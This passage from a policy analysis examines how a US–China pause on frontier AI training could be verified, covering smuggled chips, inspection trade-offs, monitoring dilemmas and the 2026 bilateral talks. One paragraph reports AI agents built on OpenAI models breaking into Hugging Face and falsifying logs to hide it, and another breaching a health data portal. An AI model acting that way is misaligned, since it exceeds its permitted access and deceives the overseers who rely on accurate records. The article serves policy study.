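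Undeclared chips are a greater problem. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The forecasts predate new American restrictions on both. Rented chips might be fairly easy to monitor, because their foreign owners could cooperate with a verifier, so a covert project would probably prefer smuggled ones.

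Even a small share of the chips could be enough for covert training. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the 100,000 H100s that *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out would complete 10^26 operations in about a month. A verifier would then depend on satellites, intercepted messages or an insider to find the site.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China do their own verification alongside the treaty's inspectorate, for redundancy. This would help most if the national agencies had their own sources. If everyone relied on the same chip records, a forged record could mislead all of them.

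Public sources could also help. Scher suggests analysing AI research papers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely does with scientific papers. He expects this to work only against people who break the rules without hiding it.

### Why would a closed state resist inspection?

Inspectors could make up for the missing staff reports only if the closed state let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state might refuse even if it meant to comply. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that the state is not cheating, but they may also reveal secrets that would help a rival in a war or an arms race. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off.

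In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. If there are no inspections, the first state will comply only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*A* − *k*

In each period, λ is the chance that secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total value that the agreement creates for the two states, and *A* is how much better off the violator would be if it succeeded than if its rival caught and punished it. *k* is the cost of the secret work, and δ measures how much the state values the next period compared with this one. The left side is the most the violator could lose by ending the agreement, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

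For example, suppose success is worth three times the value of the agreement and secret work costs nothing. If the work has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the rival must have at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the minimum rises to 50%. A violator that could finish a training run quickly would therefore require much closer monitoring.

Inspections make cheating more likely to be detected, but they can also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses. If the inspecting state learns too much about them, it may do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. The two states cannot make a deal when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

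This trade-off is worse for a closed society. Outsiders can learn a lot about American companies from newspapers, court records and former staff, so China would need fewer inspections to reach a given level of confidence. The United States starts with less information about China, and each inspection there could expose more that the Chinese government wants to hide, especially if the military runs the site. China therefore has more reason to resist inspections, even though it needs them more to reassure others.

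Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. The Special Security Office, which hid Iraq's banned weapons programmes, also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could not investigate how the weapons programmes were hidden without learning how Saddam was protected, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In recordings the Americans later captured, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Other investigators have argued that he also wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons, but fear for his own safety could explain much of the obstruction.

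Democracies have refused inspections too. After the First World War, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies and newspapers to notice. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how weak its defences were.

### Must the closed side accept more inspection?

One answer is that both sides should meet the same standard of proof, even if this means more inspections in one country. To match the open society's 87% in the invented example, the closed society would have to accept other checks that detected about 85% of violations. On this view, the closed society should accept the extra inspections because it made it dangerous for staff to speak.

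A Chinese negotiator could reply that American developers are the secretive ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released many of their models for anyone to download, while the leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. The best-known recent accidents also involved American systems. An October 2026 report by VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

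The negotiator could add that the United States is ahead, so a secret American run would be more likely than a secret Chinese one to produce a model more capable than any that exists. American law also gives staff little protection if they speak to a Chinese inspector. Beijing might therefore ask American developers to disclose their chips and large training runs first.

No Chinese official seems to have made this demand publicly in quite this form. Chinese state media and commentators have questioned Washington's motives. According to Asia Times (2026), they said the Trump administration would keep tightening its controls and wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. People who believe this could easily see a request for inspections as another attempt to slow China down. After the leaders' summit in May, however, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term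 prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

The Chinese argument is reasonable, but it does not remove the asymmetry. Releasing a finished model reveals little about the training runs a developer keeps private, while foreigners could read about OpenAI's accidents in the press. The argument is strongest for small or classified American projects, which staff would be unlikely to expose. China would have good reason to ask to inspect such projects, and Washington might find inspections as hard to accept as Beijing would.

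The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, suggests how both sides might limit the damage. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

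A similar device at a data centre might report only whether a training run had exceeded the limit. A government could accept that more easily than protected visits to a verifier's office, because an engineer could reveal far more than whether the developer is cheating. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that would tell the other side only whether a state was complying, but both states would have to trust it to keep their secrets.

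The open side could also offer concessions in exchange for extra access. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that accepts monitoring gets a better deal in return. The United States might offer lower tariffs, for example. Chips would appeal more to China but would be riskier for the United States, since they would also increase the computing power available for cheating.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

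Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, that the problems of AI verification aggravate one another, so solving one can make another worse.

A Chinese data centre could send a verifier a short daily report on how its chips are being used. AI tools could compare the reports with electricity use, job advertisements and scientific papers to find out whether a prohibited run was under way. But the same tools might reveal when a developer would release its next model, or how quickly China could assemble computing power in a crisis. Future tools might extract still more from the stored reports.

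China might respond by sending less data, which would leave the United States less sure that China was complying. American opponents of the pause could then call it unverifiable and demand more access, which would increase China's fear of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make both sides less willing to agree.

Whenever an inspection found nothing, those opponents could point out that a violation might be happening elsewhere and that no Chinese engineer could safely have reported it.

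Governments cannot decide how much doubt to accept on technical grounds alone. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two governments also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

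Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle. First, engineers should design monitoring equipment to reveal as little as possible beyond whether the inspected state is complying, and that state should be able to check what the equipment collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six limited tasks, but he does not think this proves that a whole system could withstand a hostile government.

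Second, the two sides should test their methods together before they settle their negotiating positions. They could agree in advance how large a hidden run the system must detect, and how quickly. A group of scientists did similar work for the ban on nuclear tests, but it took two decades. Quick detection matters because, as Daley notes, a system that detects a run only after someone has finished and copied the model provides information but not a warning.

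Daley argues that these effects could occur but does not measure how strong they are. The 1987 missile treaty suggests that two rivals can escape the cycle when their leaders want an agreement and accept that some violations might go unnoticed.

### Would smaller steps need less proof?

An agreement that limited the damage from cheating would be easier to accept without much evidence from staff. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that has promised to have none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Likewise, a small covert training run would matter less under a limit on the very largest runs than under a ban on all training.

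A short pause would also reduce what a violator could gain. If the United States and China stopped for three months, a secret project would gain at most three months before the other side could resume. However, staff would have less time to report violations, so the open side would have even less evidence of whether the closed side was complying. In the invented example, the chance of a report falls to about 40% in the open society and 2.5% in the closed one.

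Governments could renew the pause every three months if each side had allowed certain inspections. But a violator could continue its project through every renewal, so a verifier that had learned nothing new would have less and less reason to agree.

Daley considers an even weaker arrangement, in which states declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor them, but do not have to stop. Each state would have some warning of what its rival was building. An engineer who found an undeclared run would still have something to report, but the state would have less reason to hide it, since the run itself would be allowed. However, dangerous training could continue. Daley adds that a state that expected a permanent advantage from staying ahead would have no reason to warn its rivals.

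Rivals sometimes accept light monitoring. In her 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose agreements with little monitoring, while states that expected deception choose intensive verification. The United States and China have few informal understandings about AI, so they are probably closer to the states that expected deception.

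### Where do the US–China talks stand?

By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but there was no public sign of a commitment to pause training, verify a pause or protect staff who reported violations.

At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin official talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first such dialogue under Trump. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security.

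The summit produced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel, but reported no major breakthroughs. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said talks must not "drift toward global governance".

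The channel would need reports from inside each country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them and then agree on when to inform each other. He thought a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Other experts hoped for modest progress at first, such as an exchange of views about recent incidents and risks. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relations would allow.

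Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press accounts of their meeting do not make clear whether the dialogue took place.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither side put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

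The Chinese statement also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But the United States had just announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China was threatening to retaliate. At a regional summit in Shenzhen the same day, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. That position would be hard to reconcile with giving inspectors the right to enter American data centres. A few American politicians do want a pause, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called for an urgent one a few days later.

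The incident channel could still be useful for employee evidence if the two governments defined an incident broadly enough. For example, if a domestic report led Beijing to stop a company's covert run, Beijing could tell Washington through the channel. But the channel would carry only what Beijing chose to send. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.
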